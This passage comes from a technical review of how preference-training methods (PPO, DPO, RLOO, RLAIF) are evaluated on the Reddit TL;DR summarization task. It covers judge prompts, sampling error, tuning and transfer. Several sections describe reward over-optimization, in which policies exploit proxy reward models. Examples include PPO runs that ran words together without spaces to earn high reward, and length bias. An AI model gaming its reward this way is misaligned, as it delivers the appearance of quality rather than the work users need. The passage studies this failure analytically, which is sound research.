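| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58 | 54 | 47 |
| Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | 43 | 32 | 27 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17 | 12 | 13 |

DPO beat PPO when GPT-4 judged with the concise prompt but lost with the simple one. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to people's. That is a sensible reason, but the 61 and 57 percent still depend on the choice of prompt. The concise prompt also corrected only part of the problem, since GPT-4 still favored PPO more than people did in every comparison.

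Model judges are usually checked by how often they agree with individual human judgments. In the DPO comparison, that check would have favored the simple prompt, even though the concise prompt gave a win rate closer to the human one. GPT-4 agreed with people 70 percent of the time with the simple prompt and 67 percent with the concise one, while people agreed with each other 65 percent of the time. Combining these rates with the win rates shows that, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose PPO where a person had chosen DPO in about 20 of every 100 judgments and did the reverse in about 10. With the concise prompt, the numbers were about 18 and 14. The concise prompt led to slightly more disagreements, but they had less effect on the win rate because they largely canceled out.

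### Sampling error in a win rate

A win rate from a limited number of judgments is partly luck. For DPO's 58 percent, which comes from 272 human judgments, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{272}} \approx 0.030$$

or about three points, if the judgments are independent. The 95 percent interval then runs from 52 to 64, so DPO's lead is probably real.

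But the judgments are not independent, because two volunteers judged most of the 150 pairs of summaries. Two people who read the same pair tend to agree, so the second judgment adds less information than a new pair would. Given the 65 percent agreement, the standard error is closer to 3.4 points and the interval runs from 51 to 65.

The comparison also relied on only 11 volunteers, who judged 25 pairs each. All were Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors with a mostly technical background. If people's underlying preference for DPO varied with a standard deviation of ten points, having only 11 raters would add an error of about three points ($10/\sqrt{11}$). The total error would then be 4.5 points, and the interval would include 50 percent.

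GPT-4's two results are even less certain. With at most 150 pairs, the standard error is about four percentage points, so neither 54 nor 47 percent is distinguishable from a tie. The seven-point shift is a net change of about ten pairs. GPT-4 judged the same pairs both times, so luck in the choice of posts cannot explain the shift, but some of it may come from GPT-4's inconsistency between runs.

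Recent papers that test alignment methods on TL;DR use between 100 and 1,000 posts. The table shows how precisely samples of this size can measure win rates, assuming the rates are near 50 percent and each method is tested on a separate sample of posts. Testing two methods on the same posts usually reduces the difference in win rates needed to distinguish them.

| Posts per method | Standard error of one win rate | Gap between two methods needed for significance |
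|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 250 | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |

By this standard, distinguishing 61 percent from 57 percent would take nearly 1,200 posts. Papers sometimes overinterpret small differences. *MaPPO* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 preferred its new method to DPO in 52.86 percent of comparisons on general instructions, with a standard error of 1.74, and treats this as a consistent advantage. The 95 percent interval runs from 49.4 to 56.3 percent, so the result is compatible with no difference. The paper's human evaluation is better evidence, because a majority of five raters preferred the new method on 59.4 percent of 1,000 prompts.

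### Training runs, tuning and code

The standard error describes how much a win rate would change with different posts or judgments, but not how much it would change if the same method were trained again. In two of the four runs with one-billion-parameter models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, PPO drifted far from the supervised model and earned a high reward by running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from these two runs to the references less than 20 percent of the time. A team that trained only once might have published one of these failures as PPO's result.

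Smaller variation between runs matters too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on school mathematics, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each. Plain DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. The best variant averaged about four points more than plain DPO, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of variants tested. If each method were run only once, a gap of three or four points could easily be luck.

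Tuning can affect results more than the choice of method. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models as general assistants with many combinations of $\beta$ and the learning rate, which sets how much each step of training changes the model. For a model with four billion parameters, the best combination beat the worst by 295 Elo points, equivalent to winning 84.5 percent of direct comparisons. DPO's total improvement over the supervised model was 176 points, equivalent to a 73.3 percent win rate. The worst settings made the model worse than the supervised model it started from. Badly chosen settings could therefore make DPO look useless.

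Giving every method the same settings does not solve this, because a learning rate that suits one method may be too high for another. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses the same settings for every method on TL;DR to keep the comparison fair. It is fairer to search equally thoroughly for each method's best settings. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of several methods that, like DPO, need no separate reward model. Once tuned, the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse, and many of their published advantages disappeared. The experiments covered TL;DR, with a three-billion-parameter model and 500 test posts, as well as general instructions and mathematics.

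Rafailov and colleagues say they barely tuned $\beta$ for DPO, which would, if anything, have held DPO back. How well they tuned PPO matters more for their comparison, because PPO has many more settings and details to get right. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists over 20 of them. One is how the code handles the marker that ends a summary, which is the only place where the reward model's score is meaningful. Programmers often use the same marker to pad short texts to a common length. Training then ignores the marker, and the model may never learn to stop. Since judges tend to favor longer summaries, this shortcut could change a win rate even if the algorithm stays the same.

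PPO can also rescale the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. With rescaling, the summaries were shorter and won less often, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it. Comparing win rates without accounting for length would therefore make rescaling appear to worsen the summaries.

### Labels from a model

Researchers have also used TL;DR to test whether the human labels are necessary. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 choose between the summaries in each of OpenAI's pairs. They trained a reward model on its choices, then used that reward model to train a policy, a method they call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). For comparison, they trained a second policy the same way on the human choices. Three human evaluators ranked the resulting summaries for each item.

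| Comparison | Win rate | Estimated win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the supervised model | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF against the supervised model | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |

The evaluators liked the two policies equally. Lee and colleagues estimate that a label costs about $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. More than half of each policy's lead over the supervised model came from length, a larger share than in OpenAI's experiment. But the two policies wrote summaries of nearly the same length, so length cannot explain the tie between them.

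PaLM 2's choices matched the human labels 78 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73 to 77 percent agreement among people in OpenAI's project, but they had tested PaLM 2 only on pairs the labelers were confident about, which are easier to judge. The reward model trained on PaLM 2's choices correctly predicted held-out human preferences 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for the one trained on human choices.

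That accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the finished policy's summaries. Lee and colleagues trained another reward model on labels from a simpler prompt. It predicted human preferences better (77.9 percent), yet people preferred its policy's summaries to those of the first RLAIF policy only 41 percent of the time.

The researchers also read some of the summaries and found differences despite the tie. The policy trained on human choices sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age. The RLAIF policy was sometimes less fluent and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. OpenAI's smaller reward model similarly favored pointless requests for advice, so this tendency may come from the relationship posts that dominate TL;DR. When raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not significant.

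### Simpler reinforcement learning

PPO treats each token of a summary as a separate decision. To tell good decisions from bad ones, it trains an additional network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished summary. An older algorithm, REINFORCE, can treat the whole summary as one decision. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it needs less memory because it has no critic. In a variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy writes $k$ summaries of the same post, and the algorithm compares the reward $r_j$ of each one with the average of the others:

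$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i\neq j} r_i$$

Training makes a summary more likely if $A_j$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four summaries receive rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0, their $A_j$ values are 2.67, 0, -1.33 and -1.33. The second summary has a higher reward than two of the others, but training does not reinforce it because its reward equals the average of the other three.

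*Back to Basics* (2024) tested these algorithms on TL;DR with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 1,000 test posts with the reference summaries. The win rates were 77.9 percent for RLOO with four summaries per post, 74.2 for RLOO with two, 67.6 for PPO and 66.6 for DPO. The ten-point lead of four-summary RLOO over PPO is about five times its standard error, too large to be explained by the choice of test posts. The one-point gap between PPO and DPO could easily be chance, and it doesn't support the idea that DPO is better.

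The large lead is harder to attribute to the algorithm. The best PPO run in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, beat the references nearly 80 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 judged that run with different instructions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap between the two projects' PPO scores was larger than the gap between PPO and RLOO in *Back to Basics*. PPO may have been unusually weak in that paper. On a set of assistant dialogues there, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. The experiment shows that REINFORCE can do well on TL;DR without a critic, but showing that it beats PPO by ten points would require a PPO run that PPO's advocates accept. Nobody checked GPT-4's verdicts against human judgments, as *Back to Basics* acknowledges.

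### TL;DR in 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers that use TL;DR still use it to test a change in training. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a new method with DPO and PPO. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tries a different penalty for drifting from the starting model, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tries a new kind of reward model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) continues the work on AI labels by testing whether small models can supply them. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) instead tests methods that improve a model's output during use, without retraining the model.

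*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) is an exception because it studies summarization itself. It combines several faithfulness metrics to produce preference data for training and tests the result on TL;DR and XSum.

These papers all report how often one summary beats another, but they measure this differently. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses GPT-4 as the judge, while *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash on only 100 posts. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* keeps the concise prompt from 2023. The prompt in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* covers relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and it allows ties.

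Papers also calculate win rates differently. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* counts a draw as half a win. *Margin Adaptive DPO* shows its judge each pair of summaries in both orders, counts a win only if the judge chooses the same summary both times, and reports a net win rate. Suppose a judge consistently prefers method A on 50 of 100 posts and method B on 30, and its choice changes with the order on the other 20. Counting those 20 as draws gives A a win rate of 60 percent. Counting only consistent wins gives A 50 percent, and subtracting B's wins gives a net win rate of 20 percent.

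### Has the win rate become a new ROUGE?

Win rates on TL;DR strongly resemble ROUGE scores in some respects. ROUGE had 192 versions under one name, and a TL;DR win rate now depends on the judge, the prompt and how ties are treated, so win rates from different papers are no more comparable than ROUGE scores were. Researchers have reported gains on both measures that were too small for the measurements to support. Both measures also vary with summary length, which a training method can change without improving summaries in any way readers care about.

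*HAEPO* (2025) still uses ROUGE-L as one of several measures on TL;DR. It trains its own method on a reward that combines an F1 score, similarity in meaning and closeness in length, while DPO learns from pairs of human and model summaries. Any advantage its method shows over DPO may therefore come from the reward rather than the algorithm.

Unlike ROUGE, a model judge is given the post, so it can detect when a summary reverses the post's meaning. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67 to 70 percent of the pairs from DPO and PPO, two methods of similar quality. On pairs from OpenAI's 2020 feedback policy, ROUGE predicted human preferences no better than chance. The raters and pairs differed, but a model judge clearly can provide information about close comparisons that ROUGE does not. A judge can also be repaired if someone collects human judgments to check it against. Rafailov and colleagues partly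 repaired theirs by rewriting a prompt.

Some of the remaining weakness comes from the reference summaries rather than the judge. Reddit users' summaries are easy to beat, and when two methods both beat them nearly every time, their scores can hardly differ. Under the model of preferences that reward models use, win rates of 95 and 97 percent against the same references imply that the better method would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. With 500 posts, the two-point gap could be chance, but a 63 percent win rate in direct comparisons could not. The calculation makes less difference at lower win rates. DPO's 61 percent and PPO's 57 percent imply that DPO would win 54 percent of direct comparisons, which matches its win rate when GPT-4 compared the two using the concise prompt.

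### The case for a shared task

A comparison between two finished chatbots mixes the effects of their data, size, training and instructions. On TL;DR, researchers can hold nearly all of these constant and change only the loss, and the experiment needs little enough computing power for other teams to repeat it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* starts from an existing supervised model and an existing reward model for the task, which removes two more differences. Mahadik and colleagues' study of DPO settings on general tasks took about 11,849 hours on advanced graphics processors, more than few teams could devote to every new idea. They also found that 20 to 30 percent of a training run can give useful information about which settings will do best, so careful tuning on a small task should be feasible.

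A task that needs few resources can also expose a bad method early. Rafailov and colleagues tried an older method called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred text and lowers that of rejected text. Unlike DPO, it does not reduce the adjustment once the model ranks a pair correctly. They included it in their experiments on writing positive film reviews, but on TL;DR it wrote summaries that consisted mostly of the word "when", which was obviously a failure even without a judge or standard errors.

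TL;DR is also well suited to showing that a cheaper method performs about as well as an expensive one. DPO is simpler than PPO and needs less computing, so it is useful even if it only matches PPO. Its 58 percent, with an interval from 51 to 65, is good evidence here, since it makes a large disadvantage unlikely among raters like those volunteers. The tie between RLAIF and RLHF supports a similar conclusion about cheaper AI labels. Showing that one method is a few points better than another requires several training runs, equal tuning and a judge that people have checked on that pair of methods.

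## Tests of transfer to other tasks, data and model sizes

A developer who picks a training method for its results on TL;DR may expect the trained model to summarize a new kind of text in another product, or the reward model to judge those summaries. A team that trains a new model on a new task needs the method to work again, and a team choosing between two methods needs them to rank in the same order. A researcher who studies over-optimization on summaries expects other systems to fail in the same way. Any of these expectations can be right while the others are wrong. For example, a reward model might judge news summaries well even though the policy trained with it writes them badly.

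### From Reddit posts to news

Stiennon and colleagues had policies trained with human feedback on Reddit summaries summarize CNN/DM news articles without further training, and labelers rated the results from 1 to 7. These policies scored clearly higher than models that had only imitated Reddit summaries. The larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on CNN/DM's reference summaries, although the policy's summaries were about half as long.

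The researchers also describe these summaries as nearly as good as the references, but the references are a weak standard. Their labelers had rated them well below lead-3, a program that copies an article's first three sentences, so the policy still did worse than lead-3. Much of the shortfall probably came from length. The policy had learned to stay within TL;DR's 48-token limit, and it kept writing short summaries of articles that contained more information.

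In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's win rate against the human references fell from 61 percent on Reddit posts to 36 percent on news, and PPO's fell from 57 to 26 percent. The references also changed between the datasets, so these drops do not measure how much worse the policies became. The gap between DPO and PPO is easier to interpret, since both were compared with the same references on each dataset. Under the model of preferences that reward models use, these win rates imply that DPO would beat PPO in about 54 percent of direct comparisons on Reddit posts and 62 percent on news. DPO stayed ahead for these two trained models, though another PPO run might have transferred better or worse.

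Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of using the Reddit data with a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained one model to imitate the human summaries, trained it further with PPO to produce a second, and used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation model. GPT-4 rated best-of-16 highest, PPO second and imitation last on both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts.

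Stiennon and colleagues had concluded that feedback models generalize "much better" than supervised ones. The later result supports a narrower claim. The feedback model outperformed the supervised model on both Reddit posts and news, but its performance dropped about as much as the supervised model's in the move to news.

The reward models seem to have transferred better than the policies, perhaps because recognizing a good news summary is easier than writing one. On pairs of CNN/DM summaries, OpenAI's larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time and its smaller one 62.4 percent, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time. Kirk and colleagues' reward model was right on 75.8 percent of Reddit pairs and 71.6 percent of news pairs, and they suspect that most of this drop comes from greater disagreement among the people who judged the news pairs. They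 also point out that if the reward model had become worse at choosing, best-of-16's performance should have fallen more on news than that of the imitation model that supplied its summaries, but it did not.

However, choosing the best of 16 summaries optimizes only mildly against a reward model. By the best-of-$N$ formula, it corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8, compared with 14 and 18 for OpenAI's main policies. Neither team trained a policy on news articles against the Reddit reward model. High agreement on ordinary news summaries therefore does not show how well that reward model would work as a training target for news.

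### The same method on general instructions

OpenAI later applied the method to a far broader task, following written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Only 4.2 percent of these asked for a summary, while 45.6 percent asked the model to generate text such as a story.

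Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, such as summarization, the InstructGPT models made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

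The summarization project left open whether feedback beats imitation of good writers. InstructGPT also bears on this question, because this time the labelers wrote the examples that the supervised model imitated. InstructGPT's answers beat that model's 73 percent of the time, so feedback can improve on careful examples as well as on Reddit users' summaries. But the labelers had also ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, beyond the roughly 13,000 used for supervised training. The experiment does not show how well the supervised model would have done if the labelers had spent that extra time writing more examples.

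The method needed several changes. OpenAI's researchers screened about 40 contractors for their ability to recognize harmful text and respond to sensitive prompts, skills that had hardly mattered for summaries. To collect comparisons faster, they had labelers rank four to nine outputs at a time. Nine outputs yield 36 pairs, but each output appears in eight of them, and a reward model that treated the pairs as separate examples overfitted in a single pass through the data. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. They also kept the reward model at six billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

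The most instructive change dealt with a side effect. Training with PPO made the model worse at several standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax. They reduced them by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\right]$$

This term rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to ordinary text $x$ from the original training data, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. Strengthening the KL penalty, the safeguard used in the summarization work, reduced the reward and never fully repaired the damage. Testing a model only on summaries cannot reveal this damage.

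Users giving general instructions can also ask for something harmful, which creates a conflict between helping the user and avoiding harm that is rare in summarization. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The resulting models usually followed instructions. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no improvement.

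The researchers also had new people judge the results, as Hagendorff and Fabi recommend. These labelers had produced no training data and had not been screened, yet they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. The models had therefore learned more than the quirks of a few individuals, although the new labelers came from the same companies as the original ones.

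InstructGPT is strong evidence that a method developed largely on summaries can work on a much wider range of tasks, but much weaker evidence that results on summaries predict results elsewhere. Measuring how well they predict would require scaling up methods that did badly on summaries as well as those that did well, and few developers have a reason to spend money on the methods that did badly.

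### Rankings across tasks

Kirk and colleagues also compared their three approaches on following general instructions. PPO beat best-of-16 on all three test sets, reversing the order found on summaries, and both beat imitation. PPO's advantage over imitation was larger on the most unfamiliar test set, whose prompts each contained several steps. The reversal is hard to explain, because another team had trained the instruction models with a somewhat different procedure, and the researchers did not investigate it further.

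The evidence on DPO and PPO conflicts even when the data are the same. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Anthropic's collection of conversations with an AI assistant. They found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model did better than an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as the stand-in or better. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained models with both methods on the same collection and had GPT-4 compare the answers. PPO's answers won 42 percent of the comparisons and DPO's won 30 percent, and the rest were ties.

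Xu and colleagues found much larger differences on programming problems. The dialogue scores in the table come from a separate reward model that was not used in training. The code scores are the percentage of problems solved, and both code tasks used models with 34 billion parameters. Iterative DPO repeatedly collects new outputs from the model and trains on them.

| Task | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
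|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (reward score) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, easiest problems | 38.6 | not tested | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

After one epoch of training on pairs of correct and incorrect CodeContests programs, the DPO model wrote many meaningless code fragments and solved none of the problems. Nobody would have expected this from DPO's results on TL;DR, where it matches or beats PPO.

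Tuning is part of the explanation. With a common setup, PPO solved only 18.0 percent of the easiest APPS problems, fewer than the supervised model or iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues raised this to 44.4 percent by rescaling the learning signal within each batch, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the KL penalty's reference model toward the policy. A team that had stopped at the common setup would have reported that DPO was better for code. With seven-billion-parameter models, even tuned PPO solved slightly fewer of these problems than the supervised model (29.4 versus 30.0 percent), despite the paper's claim that PPO can surpass other methods in all cases.

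The code tasks also suited PPO better than TL;DR does, because the reward came from running each program against test cases, which left PPO no imperfect reward model to exploit. These results are therefore evidence about reinforcement learning with a nearly perfect score and provide little evidence about learning from human choices.

Another likely reason is how well the preference data cover what the model writes. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers, A, B and C. The supervised model writes A and B half the time each and never C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. DPO's loss ignores C, so it is lowest when B's probability is zero, even if A has a probability of 10 percent and C has 90 percent. PPO's KL penalty prevents this because the supervised model never writes C. The example is extreme, since real models give almost any text some probability,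 but experiments on safety data also suggest that coverage matters. A general instruction model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4 percent of the time. Training the instruction model on safe answers from the same dataset before applying DPO raised the rate to 71.8 percent, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9 percent.

The TL;DR comparisons came from models trained much like the one DPO starts from. Results on this dataset may therefore overstate how well DPO works when the preference data come from very different models.

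### Rankings across model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the study that compared 20 variants of DPO, also tested whether rankings stay the same across model sizes. It trained models from one family, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the problems, so the tests used no human judgments.

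The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by five methods. IPO uses a squared error in place of DPO's loss. KTO learns from single outputs marked good or bad, and SimPO drops the reference model and divides each output's log probability by its length. The strict rule counts an answer only if it is in the prescribed format, while the flexible rule also accepts other formats.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
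|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The study describes a complete inversion of the ranking between 1.5 billion and seven billion parameters, with SimPO going from worst to best. But which method ranks first at seven billion depends on the rule the program uses to read the answers. Under the strict rule, the correlation between the two rankings is -0.9. Under the flexible rule, SimPO comes fourth at seven billion and the correlation is only -0.3. The ranking at 1.5 billion is the same under either rule. The flexible rule is not necessarily better. SimPO scores lower with it, so it evidently picks out the wrong number in some outputs.

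Imitation falls from first to last under both rules, which is better evidence that size matters. But each method had in effect only one training run at seven billion parameters, because a programming error had fed the data in the same order every time. The researchers corrected the error but repeated the experiments only at the smaller sizes. They also trained the largest models with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters instead of training the whole model. To rule out LoRA as the cause, they compared it with full training at three billion parameters and found little difference. However, most of the strict score at that size reflected formatting, since the untrained model scored 10.7 percent under the strict rule and 62.9 percent under the flexible one. The check is therefore weak evidence about mathematical ability. Every method also used the same learning rate, which may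 have suited some methods or sizes better than others.

The finding that none of the 20 DPO variants significantly beat plain DPO needs a similar qualification. The study says five runs per variant were enough to detect differences of one percentage point. That cannot be right, because the best variant's four-point lead was not significant. Given how much plain DPO varied between runs, a lead would have to be about six points to pass the test. The data rule out large gains from changing the loss, at least with default settings, but not the gains of two or three points that many papers report on TL;DR.

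The researchers also tested their 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, without training any of them on it. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on MATH. The researchers call the new order another inversion, but each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the result is a tie. It shows that what these models had learned from GSM8K made little difference on MATH. However, a developer with a new task would normally train on that task, and the methods might then differ as much as they did on GSM8K.

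### Over-optimization and length bias

Stiennon and colleagues had measured over-optimization by asking people to judge summaries from a handful of policies. A detailed curve would require far more judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they call the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies. The prompts were general instructions like those used for InstructGPT.

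The gold score first rose and then fell, as quality had on summaries. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, which depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the score would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gain would fall to zero at a divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

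The fall suggests that policies learn to produce kinds of output that the proxy systematically overrates. Random errors in the proxy do not explain it. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher proxy scores still improves true quality on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Larger proxies and more data delayed the problem or made it milder. A larger policy did not make it worse, since the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

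The weakness of this design is that it uses a gold model instead of human judges. If the gold model and the proxy both wrongly score an output highly, it counts as good, so the experiment may understate the problem. The summarization experiment used human judges but covered a narrow task and few policies, so the two studies complement each other.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the supervised model. With weak KL constraints, the best results often came after training on a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. The smallest models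 (one billion parameters) declined most, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The researchers report similar trends for another model family and for Anthropic's dialogue data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but so did their best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$. The evidence that the shape of the curve transfers is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula. A developer also cannot use a curve from TL;DR to calculate when quality will start to fall on another dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

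Length bias is a milder form of the same problem. In the 2024 experiments on TL;DR, length explained more of the variation in the implied rewards of small models than of large ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features. Correcting for length during training changed the results but did not prevent over-optimization, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited.

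Outside summarization, Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models also tend to write longer answers to general instructions. InstructGPT had a related habit of hedging at length. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because labelers were told to reward humility and the reward model learned to favor it. The pointless requests for advice in OpenAI's Reddit summaries probably had a similar origin.

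### Accuracy tests for reward models

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred output higher. Accuracy is useful for choosing a training target only if more accurate reward models lead to better policies. The summary experiments give reason to doubt that they do. Lee and colleagues had already found that people preferred the policy trained with the less accurate of two reward models.

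In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues were able to test the assumption on many models at once, because every policy trained with DPO or a similar method implies its own reward model. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied reward had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, there was no clear relationship. A benchmark that compares reward models of many sizes could appear to predict policy quality for the same reason, yet not help a developer choose between two reward models of the same size.

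An implied reward may behave differently from a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for testing reward models on held-out pairs, though they call it weak. Proxy reward models with the same loss on those pairs tended to hold up about equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their test pairs also came from the policy that was about to be optimized, while a public benchmark has to use outputs from other models.

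Accuracy weights every test pair equally, but training pushes a policy toward the outputs that the reward model overrates most. Two reward models could each be right on 75 percent of pairs, even if one makes small errors throughout and the other greatly overrates a single odd phrase. A policy trained against the second would soon learn to use that phrase, which would hardly ever appear in a test set of ordinary outputs.

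### Whether failures transfer better than rankings

In these experiments, failures such as over-optimization seem to carry over to new settings far more consistently than rankings of methods do. Over-optimization has appeared on summaries with human judges, on summaries with GPT-4 as the judge, in dialogue, and on general instructions with a simulated judge. But best-of-16 and PPO switched order between tasks, DPO and PPO switched order between research teams, and imitation went from first to last between model sizes.

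But the count uses a looser standard for over-optimization than for rankings. Over-optimization counts as transferring if quality falls at any point, and an experimenter can keep training until it does, while a ranking has to come out in the same order. The difference shrinks when the standards are closer. The rough ranking of feedback above imitation held on Reddit posts, news, general instructions and dialogue, though not for small models on mathematics. The details of over-optimization transferred poorly, since the point at which quality began to fall depended on the training method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

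Selective reporting also favors failures, because a team that looks for a known failure on a new task and finds nothing has less to publish. Kirk and colleagues are unusually open about this. They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that the PPO model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the imitation model's. They found no meaningful difference in initial tests on general instructions, so they reported only the summary results, which they called the most compelling. They suspect their measures do not suit long answers, and the loss of variety may well occur there too. But someone who read only the reported measurements could easily assume that the loss had been found on both tasks.

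Selective publication has the opposite effect on rankings. A reversal is more newsworthy than a third study that finds the same order, so published comparisons may exaggerate how unstable rankings are. Both effects make failures appear to transfer better, relative to rankings, than they do.

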